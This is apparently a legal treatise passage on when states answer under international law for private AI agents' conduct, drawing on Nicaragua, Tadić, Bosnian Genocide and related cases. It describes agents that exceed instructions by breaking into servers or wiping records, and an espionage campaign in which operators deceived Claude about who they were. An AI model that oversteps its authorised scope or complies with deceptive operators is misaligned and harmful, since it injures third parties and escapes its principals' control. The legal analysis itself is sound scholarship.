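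### How Article 5 works

Under Article 5, the conduct of a body that is not a state organ is an act of the state if the state's law has empowered the body "to exercise elements of the governmental authority" and the body was acting in that capacity at the time. A claim can fail on any of these points. A prison caterer has a government contract but no public power. A militia may police a town without any law empowering it to do so. A security company may run a detention centre for the government but injure someone while working for a mining firm.

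The Commission's commentary gives examples of private parties with public powers. Private prison guards may hold powers of detention and discipline, and airlines may hold powers of immigration control or quarantine. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when it uses those police powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys trains.

Article 5 applies regardless of who owns the company or whether the government supervises it. It covers a body that has "an independent discretion or power to act", so a claimant need not show that anyone in government was directing the company, let alone its agent. Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security?*, warns that states could use "autonomous" AI to evade responsibility, as they have used private military companies, because the more independent an actor is, the less of its conduct international law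 attributes to a state. That is a fair description of the tests based on dependence and control, but under Article 5 the company's independence is no defence for the state.

The company, not the agent, must be the body that holds the power. According to the International Law Commission, the phrase "person or entity" in Articles 4, 5 and 7 includes any natural or legal person, such as an office holder, a department or a commission. An AI agent is neither, which also weakens the argument that software could be an "entity" under Article 4. The company therefore exercises its power through the agent, and the relevant human conduct is the company's decision to use it, much as it was the officials' decision in the ministry case.

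### Which tasks are governmental

The Commission chose not to define governmental authority. Ballesteros Moya (2015), in *The Privatization of the Use of Force*, recounts that the United Kingdom and Germany wanted clearer guidance. James Crawford, the Commission member then in charge of the draft, declined to define it because what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. He left it to the claimant to show that the damage came from the exercise of public power. A tribunal hearing a claim against Romania in 2005 found "no common understanding in international law" of what makes an act governmental.

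The commentary gives four pointers to governmental authority rather than a definition. They are the content of the powers, the way the state confers them, the purposes for which the body is to use them, and how far the body is accountable to the government for their use. In the visa example, the content counts heavily in favour of governmental authority, since a refusal keeps someone out of a country and no private customer could order one. The purpose, which is to control a border, also counts heavily in favour.

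*Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict* (Maddocks, 2019) argues that the other two pointers, how the power was conferred and how accountable the company is, are less helpful. A government can confer the same power by statute or by contract, so the method is a poor guide to the nature of the power. Giving much weight to accountability could undermine the rule, because a state would then gain by failing to supervise its contractors. For example, a border agency that never asked for the agent's logs would have a better defence than one that read them every week.

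Relying on tradition is also a problem because traditions change as governments outsource. In 1971 Roberto Ago, who drafted an early version of the rule, counted public transport and the post among public tasks, which few lawyers would do now. Ago also thought it absurd for a state to answer for a function when its own officials perform it but not when someone else does. If most governments let companies' agents screen visa applications, one of them may eventually argue that screening is an ordinary commercial service.

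Maddocks, a British Army officer, therefore prefers tests that do not depend on how much a particular state outsources. She first splits a contractor's work into separate tasks, since the same company may question prisoners and cook their meals. Some tasks, such as offensive combat and policing, are governmental by nature. For others, she asks whether a company could lawfully do the work for a private client without the state's permission. If not, the task is very probably governmental. If it could, the task may still be governmental, and she looks at where the work takes place, whom it benefits, how closely it is tied to military or other government activity, and what tools the state supplied.

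The private-client test and the attention to context come from the law of state immunity, which governs when one country's courts may hear a claim against another country. English courts have treated medical care and teaching at American air bases in Britain as sovereign activities because of their setting, although anyone can run a clinic or a school. The British government has objected that principles developed for immunity do not necessarily suit state responsibility. The analogy with immunity is useful, but a tribunal could reject it.

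The table applies these tests to work that governments might give to a company's agent.

| Task | Governmental? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogating detainees | Yes | It is a coercive power over people in custody |
| Selecting targets | Yes | Combat belongs to the state |
| Deciding who may enter a country | Yes | The commentary names immigration control |
| Analysing intelligence | Usually | It feeds military or police operations; reading public sources for a private client would not count |
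| Defending networks | Depends on the network | Defending an air-defence system probably counts; setting up an army's computer network does not |
| Translation | Depends on the setting | Brochures are a commercial job; interpreting during an interrogation is part of a public one |
| Logistics | Disputed | Anyone can deliver goods, but the goods may keep an army fighting |

Specialists disagree most about logistics. Maddocks thinks that many services for armed forces in a war zone could count as the exercise of public powers, partly because insurgents attack supply workers as readily as soldiers. Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail, whose book on privatised war she cites, exclude catering, reconstruction and deliveries, even when an army in the field depends on them. Their view fits the commentary's railway example better, because buying trains is a commercial act even though the railway needs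 them to move its police.

### Contract or statute

The words "empowered by the law of that State" seem to require a statute, but most governments hire companies by contract. Ballesteros Moya points out that the text doesn't specify which is needed. The commentary suggests that a contract can be enough, because it gives the example of prison guards working for firms that the state has "contracted". Strictly, a contract is not itself law, so some general legal authority must allow the agency to sign it. Crawford accepted a lawful public contract as sufficient on that basis. In the United Kingdom, ministers can make such contracts under executive powers, while other countries require specific legislation.

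A contract does not have to list everything the company may do. On Maddocks's reading, a contract for armed guards should specify whom or what they protect, their equipment and whether they may use force, but it can leave out the patrol schedule. By the same reasoning, a contract for visa screening need not mention AI. But general permission is not enough. The commentary excludes a law that merely "permits activity as part of the general regulation of the affairs of the community", so licensing AI developers does not by itself make their agents' conduct attributable to the state.

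Court orders are harder to classify. Microsoft carried out six operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, before it began working on them with the US government. Companies ask a judge for permission before such operations. The judge is a state organ, so the order looks like empowerment by law. But American police need similar orders for the same work, which suggests that the judge is checking a power rather than conferring one. Maddocks leaves the question open. It will matter more if companies give these operations to agents that can cross borders in seconds.

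International tribunals have mostly applied the rule to bodies closer to the state than an AI company would be. In 1999 a World Trade Organization panel held that Canadian milk marketing boards were government agencies under the farm-trade agreement, although Canada had not formally made them so. The panel cited the Commission's draft in support. The case was fairly easy because federal or provincial governments had explicitly delegated the powers the boards used.

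*Helnan v Egypt*, decided in 2006, went further. A Danish hotel company brought a claim over the conduct of a company that was wholly owned by the Egyptian government and active in privatising the tourism industry on its behalf. The tribunal attributed the state-owned company's actions in that process to Egypt "even if" no law had officially empowered it. Read literally, this removes Article 5's condition that the law must empower the entity. But the tribunal had already found jurisdiction on other grounds, and it also relied on the state's close control of the company, so the decision is weak authority for attributing an independent contractor's acts to a state.

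### Visas, targets and spare parts

In the **visa** variant, the company's agent decides which applicants may enter, and breaks into a foreign police database to check their criminal records. Border control is governmental and the contract gives the company its power, so Article 5 should apply. The state might argue that the company only sorts the files and that an officer makes every decision. That argument has some force if officers really do decide. If they approve whatever the agent recommends, the content of the company's power is much the same as if it decided alone. The intrusion was also part of the screening, because its purpose was to assess the applicants. The foreign state would still have to establish a breach, most likely of its sovereignty.

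In the targeting variant, an army hires a company to choose targets, and the company's agent selects a building full of civilians. No private client could lawfully buy this service. If the company's staff run the agent, its conduct is attributable to the state under Article 5. If the company sells the software and soldiers run it, the sale is commercial, but the soldiers' use of it is still an act of the state, under Article 4.

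In the **supplies** variant, the agent maintains software that tracks an army's spare parts. While looking for a part number, it breaks into a foreign manufacturer's server. Article 5 would probably not apply, because airlines and hauliers buy the same kind of service and the company has no power over anyone. That is so even though the customer is an army and the intrusion may do more harm than the one in the visa variant. If the software kept weapons in action during a war, a claimant could argue from context, but would be relying on the most disputed part of the law. The manufacturer would do better to sue the company.

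### When the company hands its power to an agent without permission

If the visa contract requires trained staff to read every application and the company secretly uses an agent instead, the state should still be responsible, even if the border agency argues that it never empowered any software. Article 7, the rule that holds a state responsible for soldiers who disobey orders, also applies to a body "empowered to exercise elements of the governmental authority". The company had the power to screen applicants and used it in a forbidden way. If a breach of contract ended the state's responsibility, any government could protect itself by banning AI in its contracts and never checking whether anyone obeyed the ban.

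Attribution to the state is less certain if the company passes the work to another company. Maddocks discusses a military contractor that subcontracts the operation of equipment without the state's consent. The state has not empowered the subcontractor, so the subcontractor's acts are arguably not attributable to the state, especially if the state ends the arrangement as soon as it finds out. They may be attributable if the state knows about the arrangement and tolerates it.

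An AI agent has no legal existence apart from the company that runs it, so it is not a second contractor. Renting the underlying model from a developer is closer to buying software, and does not by itself subcontract the company's power. The case is harder if the developer takes over the screening, for example by running the agent and sending back finished decisions. A claimant could then rely on the original company's own conduct, because the company held the public power and exceeded its authority by giving it away, and Article 7 attributes that conduct to the state.

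Article 7 also applies when the company may use an agent but the agent exceeds its authority. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers on cyber operations, gives a close parallel, which Maddocks adopts. In its example, a state empowers a company to defend government networks by passive means only, but the company "hacks back" into other people's systems. The hacking is attributable to the state because it is incidental to the defence. Maddocks reasons similarly about contract interrogators who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Even if their contract forbade the abuse, they committed it in the course of interrogation, so she attributes it to the United States.

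Conduct unconnected with the public task is not the state's act. An example would be an intrusion by the visa company's agent while it researches competitors for a private client. The British government once asked the Commission about a harder case, in which a private railway guard in uniform arrests a suspect near the station for a crime unrelated to the railway. For a human guard, much depends on whether he relied on the uniform. The nearest equivalent of the uniform for an agent might be the access the state gave it. An agent that entered the police database with the border agency's credentials would look much more official than one that used a stolen password, although either could be doing the agency's work.

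Under the commentary, a tribunal can also attribute excesses to the state without deciding whether each was official or private, if they recur so often that the state knew or should have known of them. An agent can repeat the same intrusion for every applicant it screens, so within days a government may no longer be able to avoid responsibility by arguing that the intrusions were private.

### Outsourcing without paperwork

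A state can try to avoid Article 5 by never formally conferring the power. Early in the Syrian war, the government armed an estimated 10,000 civilians, known as the Shabbiha, who helped to crush demonstrations. They were plainly doing police work, but apparently no Syrian law authorised it. On a strict reading of Article 5, the government would then benefit from failing to follow its own law. The same could happen with AI if an intelligence service, without putting anything in writing, encouraged a company to use its agents against foreign networks.

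The Commission answered that other grounds of attribution remain. A body that depends completely on the state can count as its organ, and a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs or controls, or later adopts as its own. Crawford kept the reference to domestic law in Article 5 partly because he thought the rule on instructions and control covered informal arrangements. But that rule requires proof about the particular operation, which outsiders rarely have. *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026) argues that the tests of dependence and control do not fit modern dealings with private military companies and let states use these companies with impunity. It proposes instead that a state be responsible whenever it employs a company for functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments, and maintains that this is already customary law.

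Maddocks also wants a broader rule, but she still requires a positive act of empowerment, whether or not it complied with domestic law. The drafting history supports her argument. Ago's 1971 text required no legal authorisation, the Commission added the requirement three years later without clearly explaining why, and Japan later proposed deleting it. The International Court of Justice has twice referred to Article 5 without mentioning domestic law, although it did not attribute any conduct on that basis in either case. The words of the article and the commentary's description of it as "a narrow category" weigh against her argument. A tribunal could accept the broader reading, but a claimant would be unwise to depend on it.

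Even the broader reading would not cover every agent. In the hackers case, a victim would need evidence that the Chinese state gave the group a public task, perhaps by supplying tools or training. Proof that the authorities knew and did nothing would not be enough. In the laboratory case, no public evidence suggests that the United States had given OpenAI any public function.

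## When a state instructs or controls a private agent, or later adopts its acts

Governments also use people who hold no public power. An intelligence service might pay a freelance hacker to copy a foreign ministry's files, although no law authorises the hacker to act for the state. Under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, what a person or group does is the state's own act if the state instructed them to do it, or directed or controlled them while they did it. The work does not have to be governmental. If an army told the company that tracks its spare parts to break into a manufacturer's server, the intrusion would be the state's act under Article 8, even though Article 5 probably would not apply.

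Article 11 covers conduct that a state neither ordered nor controlled but later claimed as its own. Courts worked out both rules in disputes about guerrillas, militias and a crowd of militants. To apply them to an AI agent, one first has to decide whether the state must control the agent or the people who run it.

### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 lists instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one. A state gives instructions when it tells someone to carry out a task. Direction and control describe a continuing relationship, in which the state steers an operation while others carry it out. In each case, the state's involvement must extend to the conduct that broke the law. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, owning a company is not enough unless the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular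 result.

The leading authority is *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It dealt with two groups paid by the United States. The first was made up of Latin American operatives whom the CIA called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". In 1983 and 1984, people paid by the agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports, blew up an oil pipeline and destroyed storage tanks at the port of Corinto. American officials planned and supervised these operations and supplied the boats. The court attributed the operations to the United States.

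The second group was the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The United States largely financed, trained, armed and organised their main force. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the murders, kidnappings and torture that the contras committed. The court disagreed, reasoning that the contras could have committed these abuses without American control even if the United States had chosen the targets and planned the whole operation. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

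In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test as too strict for organised armed groups. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes against Muslims and Croats in north-western Bosnia. Some of the charges applied only if the conflict was international, which depended on the link between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia. The appeal judges asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the army. To have it, Yugoslavia had to help organise, coordinate or plan the army's activities as well as pay for and equip it, but it did not have to order any particular crime. For lone individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

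The International Court of Justice considered the looser test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than seven thousand Muslim men and boys there in July 1995. Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the court should look at Serbia's control over the whole campaign. The judges held that the rule stays the same however grave the crime. They found no proof that Serbia had ordered the massacre or controlled the operation in which it took place.

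They declined to follow the tribunal, partly because it tried individuals and had no need to rule on state responsibility. They said overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but as a test of state responsibility it stretched the connection between a state and the act "almost to breaking point". A state answers only for its own conduct, and someone who takes its money and weapons may still be acting on their own behalf.

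### Groups with no real independence

A claimant can sometimes avoid Article 8 by showing that the group depended so completely on the state that it was in effect a state organ. This is in one respect harder to prove than effective control, because the claimant must show dependence across the whole relationship, but a claimant who succeeds can hold the state responsible for everything the group did in that role. The contras did not meet this test in 1986, and neither did the Bosnian Serb army in 2007, when the judges took its disagreements with Belgrade over strategy as a sign of some real independence.

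The separatists of eastern Ukraine met the complete-dependence test. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights applied that test under Article 4 and attributed their conduct to Russia from 11 May 2014, so it did not need to find effective or overall control under Article 8. Russian officers had held command positions in the armed groups from the start, and Russia had supplied weapons on a large scale, including the missile system that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The court found that Russia had devised the separatists' strategy and tactics and given them "direct and critical combat support". The International Court of Justice had looked for the same two features in the contras' relationship with the United States and had not found them proved.

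The choice of test helped the claimants. As Khachatryan (2025) observes in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia was accountable whether a Russian officer or a separatist gave the order to fire at MH17. Under the effective control test, who gave the order might have been the main issue.

In the judgment, "effective control" refers to control of territory. The European Court of Human Rights uses it to decide whether people were within a state's jurisdiction, and so whether the state had human rights obligations toward them. The court could therefore find that Russia effectively controlled Donetsk without finding that it controlled a particular artillery attack.

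A hacking group could qualify as a de facto organ if its money, tools and targets all came from one government. Many groups that researchers call state-sponsored would probably not qualify, because they also steal for profit or sell to several customers.

### Adopting an act afterwards

On 4 November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In 1980 the International Court of Justice did not attribute the seizure itself to Iran, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state that day. Later congratulations from Iranian leaders did not change this. On 17 November, however, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former shah. The court held that the decree turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

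Article 11 is based largely on that judgment. It attributes conduct to a state "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. Approval alone is not enough. The commentary also discusses the 1960 capture of Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires by Israelis whom Golda Meir, then foreign minister, described as a volunteer group. If it is doubtful whether such people acted on a state's instructions, the state can remove the doubt by clearly adopting their conduct later.

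A government that praises a hacking group, or quietly reads the files that the group's agent stole, has therefore not adopted the intrusion. But if it learns that a private agent has got into a neighbour's power grid, and announces that the access will continue until the neighbour makes a concession, its conduct is very close to Iran's. If officials take over the agent's account and keep the agent running, the claimant doesn't need Article 11 for what follows, because state organs are then operating the agent themselves.

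### Prompts, permissions and the off switch

Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither, so an official who prompts an agent is not instructing anyone in the article's sense. The prompt is part of the official's own conduct, which Article 4 attributes to the state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that a military cyber command deploys, and argues that a system's autonomy does not change the analysis under either article.

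Article 8 becomes relevant when private people stand between the government and the agent. It concerns the state's control over the people who deploy the agent, not their control over the agent. In 2007 the International Court of Justice explained that a state is responsible under this rule because its own organs gave the instructions or exercised the control. The claimant must therefore identify someone in government who did so. Proof that a hacker had complete command of an agent shows what the hacker did, but the hacker may have no connection with any government.

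A prompt that an official writes and gives to private operators to run can still be an instruction. How much it covers depends on how specific it is. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on when civilians who use AI for cyber operations are taking a direct part in hostilities under the law of war, sorts such operations into five levels partly for this reason. The specificity of the goal matters for attribution too. "Use this password to enter the server and copy the staff records" plainly covers a break-in, while "Find out who works at the ministry" does not. "Get the ministry's staff records" is a harder case because it leaves the method to the agent. If the official knows that the records are not public and that the ministry will not hand them over, a break-in is the obvious way to obey, and a tribunal should treat it as instructed.

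A state might instead write the system prompt, the standing text that sets an agent's role and limits before any user gives it a task. The *Nicaragua* case offers a rough parallel. In 1983 the CIA produced a manual on psychological warfare for the contras that included advice on how to "neutralize" judges and police officials. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing and distributing the manual. But it did not attribute any resulting killings to the United States, since general guidance to a private group falls far short of control over a particular operation.

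The parallel is imperfect because people can depart from a manual much more easily than a model can depart from its system prompt. Edgar Chamorro, a rebel leader, said he had the worst pages torn out of the copies his force distributed. When a state writes a system prompt that tells a private group's agent to enter any government network it finds, the people who run the agent have accepted a standing order, not just advice. The resulting intrusions could be on the state's instructions even if no official picked the victims.

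The permissions a state grants can also be evidence of its control over an operation. A ministry paying for a group's computing power and giving it general hacking tools resembles the United States arming the contras, which the court held was not enough for attribution. But stolen credentials for one foreign server have one obvious use, so handing them over with a task is good evidence that the state planned that operation.

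The International Court of Justice has treated a power comparable to switching an agent off as insufficient to establish control. A congressional committee had reported that the United States could control the contras only by stopping its aid. The court accepted that this created a potential for control, then asked how far the United States had actually used it. By the same reasoning, a government that could shut down a private company's agent but never looked at what it was doing would not have controlled the operation. If an official followed the agent's progress and approved each break-in before it happened, the case for control would be much stronger, and the state would have difficulty denying responsibility.

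Engineers and policy writers often use "control" in another sense, to mean that a state can understand, predict and stop its own system. Nayak and colleagues propose a five-part score for this. The ability to override the system carries the most weight, 30 percent, though they call the weights illustrative. A system scores zero on that part if nobody can abort it and one if a designated operator always can. Such a score might help to show whether a state took care, but it would be a bad test of attribution. If attribution required a high score, a state that built an agent it could not stop would score badly and so escape responsibility for its own recklessness.

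The proposed treaty clause is also a problem because it would excuse a state whose system scored above the threshold at deployment and then caused harm by acting outside its programmed limits. A state has no such excuse today when its soldiers or officials exceed their orders.

### A search for public data that ends in a break-in

Suppose an intelligence service asks a private research firm to collect a neighbouring country's shipping data from public sources. The firm gives the job to an AI agent, which breaks into the port authority's server when the public figures prove incomplete. If a ministry had run the agent, the state would have been responsible for the break-in despite the ministry's order to use only public sources. The rule is less strict when a private actor goes beyond the state's instructions.

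Under the commentary, the test is whether the unauthorised conduct "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". A state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not, according to the commentary, generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The word "incidental" can mislead because the commentary uses it in two senses. In this test it describes a step taken to accomplish the mission, but elsewhere the commentary excludes conduct that escaped the state's control and was "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation, meaning that it was on the margins of the operation.

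The break-in was incidental in the first sense, because the agent entered the server to get shipping data, which was the whole purpose of the job. Breaking into a bank to pay for more computing time would less clearly be incidental, and breaking in to help another of the firm's clients would clearly go beyond the mission. Still, the service asked for something lawful and named the permitted sources. If it did nothing more, the general rule about lawful instructions should prevail, and the break-in is probably not the state's act.

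The result changes if the service controlled the operation. Under the commentary, conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable to the state even when the people involved ignore particular instructions. If an officer was reading the agent's log, saw it probing the server and told the firm to carry on, the state could no longer rely on its instruction to use public sources.

What officials knew in advance should also matter. The rule about lawful instructions makes sense for a human researcher, who can be expected to understand that a request for public data doesn't include breaking into servers, but less so when the service knows that the agent has done this on earlier jobs. An official who renews the same instruction, wants the same complete results and changes nothing about the agent's access is close to ordering another break-in. No court has decided such a case, but a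 tribunal could reach that conclusion by interpreting the instruction in context, without changing Article 8.

Even so, the state does better in this example than if it had run the agent itself. That gives governments a reason to leave risky searches to private firms and keep their own officials away from the logs.

### The hackers case

Claude did most of the tactical work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, but this matters little for attribution. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, so the intrusions were their conduct. Whether the intrusions can also be attributed to China depends on who the operators were and what officials had told them, neither of which is publicly known.

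| What evidence might show about the operators | Rule | Were the intrusions China's acts? |
|---|---|---|
| They were intelligence or army officers on duty | Article 4 | Yes, even if they exceeded their orders |
| A ministry gave contract hackers the list of targets | Article 8, instructions | Yes, for the organisations on the list |
| An official supervised the campaign and approved the break-ins | Article 8, direction or control | Yes |
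| Contract hackers chose their own targets and offered the results to a ministry | Article 8 | Probably not, since buying the results is not control of the operation |
| The group had no money, tools or plans except the state's | Complete dependence, Article 4 | Yes, if it had no real independence |
| The authorities knew of the group and left it alone | No rule of attribution | No, though China may have failed in a duty to prevent harm |

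Anthropic's label, "state-sponsored", could fit every row except perhaps the last. Article 11 does not make the campaign attributable to China, since China has not claimed it as its own.

The agent's independence would matter if it had gone further than the operators wanted. Suppose a ministry told contract hackers to copy files from a chemical manufacturer, and the agent wiped the company's safety records while covering its tracks. Covering tracks is a normal part of a secret intrusion, so the deletion would be incidental to an operation that was unlawful from the start, and the commentary's protection for states that give *lawful* instructions would not apply. If the agent had instead entered an unrelated hospital's network, the state could more plausibly argue that this went beyond the mission, unless its officials were in effective control at the time.

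Anthropic itself did not act on the state's instructions by running Claude as a commercial service, though one might argue that it did because its servers carried out what the operators typed. Article 8 requires the company, as a legal person, to have acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control in the relevant conduct. Nobody at Anthropic agreed to take part in an espionage operation. The operators deceived the model about who they were, and the company banned their accounts when it found out. Anthropic provided them with the same service it provided to other customers, as a telephone company does when spies use its lines.

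If a government had instead asked the company to remove safeguards for a particular group, and staff had complied knowing what the group intended, the company would have acted on that state's instructions. Its part in the operation would be attributable to that state, even if the government was not the company's own.

### Proving the link

Records of an AI-run operation can be unusually detailed, but different parties often hold different parts of them. In the hackers case, Anthropic could see what the operators asked for and what the model did. The operators or the Chinese authorities would hold any records of payments, orders and conversations with officials. The company's logs can therefore prove how people used the agent, but not whom they worked for. If the operators had run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, no outside company would have had those logs.

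Logs may also omit the most useful detail, which is how specific the human's goal was. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* finds that existing technical tools for AI governance do not record this. It suggests that cooperative platforms could start recording it, but acknowledges that access would be limited and that users could game the categories. For attribution, such records would help most where an official's words reached the agent unchanged. If a hacker rewrote a ministry's order as a harmless-looking security test, the records would show only the rewritten request.

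The standard of proof is high. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and in 2007 it applied that standard to the attribution of genocide. It has not set a single standard for lesser claims, so a claimant alleging an ordinary intrusion would probably face a lower but uncertain one. The European Court of Human Rights required proof beyond reasonable doubt in the case against Russia.

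Courts differ more in what they do when a government withholds evidence. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out. The International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to produce them, and only noted Bosnia's suggestion that the judges draw their own conclusions. The European Court of Human Rights was more willing to draw inferences when Russia took no part in the later proceedings and never explained its military decisions, though the judges also relied on a very large body of other evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice had accepted that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state exclusively controls the place where the proof lies. A tribunal could extend that reasoning to servers under a state's exclusive control.

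Claims of responsibility need the same caution as denials. Chamorro said in an affidavit that the CIA told his rebels to take credit for attacks by its own operatives. The International Court of Justice suspected that part of his account was hearsay, but after weighing all the evidence, it still attributed several of those attacks to the United States. An AI agent can now produce false clues, such as code comments in a language that points to the wrong country, much faster than a person can.

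*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which is meant to organize this kind of evidence into three levels. Technical attribution depends on whether forensic evidence shows that a state's system carried out the operation. Operational attribution requires a documented record of who configured and activated the system. Command attribution depends on whether the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable precautions.

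The technical level is largely the tracing that security researchers already do. The command level comes from the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and concerns a commander's personal guilt, so a state can be responsible even if nobody meets its test. Only the operational level directly addresses the link between a state and the deployment, and it requires more than the law does, since Article 4 requires proof that a state organ acted but not an authorisation record.

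NotPetya, one of the paper's examples, shows the difference. This destructive software spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated ten billion dollars of damage in 65 countries. In 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, over NotPetya and other operations. Under the framework, technical attribution is resolved but operational attribution is undocumented, because nobody has published the order. But if the officers, acting in their official roles, did what the indictment alleges, their conduct was Russia's under Article 4 even without a published order.

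The framework is more useful as a checklist for investigators, because it separates evidence about machines from evidence about people and does not treat proof at one level as proof at another. Malik and colleagues say they do not claim to improve the standards of evidence. They add a fourth, non-legal level, under which a government would notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems. By their count, at most one of the six bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notice today. The notice would create a dated record outside the military, but a foreign victim would see only a redacted summary, if anything. The requirement would not cover private hackers unless the state admitted that it had authorised them.

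### Whether to loosen the test for cyber operations

The effective control test serves victims of covert operations poorly, because a ministry can choose a hacking group, pay it and tell it which industries are of interest while avoiding orders about any one target. AI agents make this easier by letting a small group run many intrusions at once with little supervision. Officials then send fewer messages that could be intercepted, and the state gets most of the benefit of control without exercising it.

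One response would be to apply the overall control test to cyber operations. A state that finances and equips a group and helps to plan its campaign would then answer for the group's intrusions, without proof that it controlled each one. The test would probably cover a disciplined contractor that works under a ministry's general plan. It would do less about the looser networks that worry many governments, because even the Yugoslavia tribunal required specific instructions for groups without a real organisation.

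Governments have some legitimate reasons to be cautious about attributing an intrusion to another state. A victim state that does so may take countermeasures, which are acts against the other state that would otherwise be unlawful. A mistake could therefore start a dispute between two governments over something criminals did. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that accusations should be substantiated, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The Tallinn Manual likewise treats the use of government infrastructure as usually not enough by itself.

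A looser test would also apply to the states that invoke it against others, so governments that buy hacking tools, subsidise AI companies or arm rebels abroad could have to answer for much more than they ordered. Britain has long maintained that a state has no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation, and other governments share that view. If the test were looser and the evidence secret, an accused state would have few ways to clear itself. Most published national positions on cyber operations keep to the wording of Article 8, and some, including the Dutch one of 2019, refer to effective control.

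In 2013 the American legal scholar Peter Margulies proposed a different change, a "virtual control" test. If a victim shows that a state funded and equipped a private cyber group, the state would have to prove that it was not responsible for what the group did. This addresses the lack of access to evidence more directly than overall control does, though a state may find it very hard to prove that it gave no order. A more cautious version would leave the burden of proof on the claimant but let a tribunal draw inferences when a state that demonstrably employed the group refuses to produce its records. In the hackers case, even that version would require evidence that a Chinese ministry employed the operators, and no such evidence has been made public so far.

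## When a state fails to stop a private agent from doing harm abroad

A victim state that cannot link hackers to a foreign government can still ask what that government did to stop them. Under the duty of due diligence, a government must take reasonable steps to stop people under its authority from harming other states. If it does not, it is responsible for its own omission, such as failing to send a warning or enforce a rule, although the harmful act itself is still treated as private.

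In the Tehran embassy case, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible from the first day for failing to protect the embassy, although the seizure itself was not Iran's act. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) points out in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) that Iran knew of the danger and could have acted.

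### From smelter fumes to climate change

The first case to recognise a duty to prevent environmental harm across borders concerned a private company. A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. In its final award of 1941, the tribunal declared that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that injures another state by fumes, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal fix compensation, which made the case easier than a fully contested claim.

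The 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters, added a knowledge requirement. A state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters.

The two cases support different duties. Albania had to act against a wrong it knew about, whereas Canada had to control a lawful business that endangered a neighbouring state. If a gang uses an AI agent to rob foreign banks, the state's duty resembles Albania's. But a laboratory that trains an agent is running a lawful business, and its staff may not intend to break into anything, so a claimant would have to rely on a duty like Canada's.

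The International Law Commission codified that duty in 2001, in a separate set of articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Other articles require the state to authorise such activities in advance, assess their risks and notify the states they might affect. The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They would probably apply to an agent that opened a dam, but not to one that copied a database. Costa Rica considers that the duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm done through computers.

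In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the court found that the Srebrenica massacre was not Serbia's act but still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it. Serbia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, must have been aware of a serious risk, and did nothing. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian pressure would have worked to establish responsibility, but it received no compensation because nobody had shown that such pressure would have saved the victims. The duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the judges said they were not laying down a rule for every duty of prevention. Later courts have nevertheless borrowed their standard, under which a state must use all means reasonably available to it but need not succeed.

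The most useful authority for AI is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court rejected some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases because private companies emit most of them. It said that states have a duty to regulate private actors, and that a state's failure to do so is attributable to the state even if the companies' conduct is not. A state may therefore be responsible if it has not passed the laws needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction.

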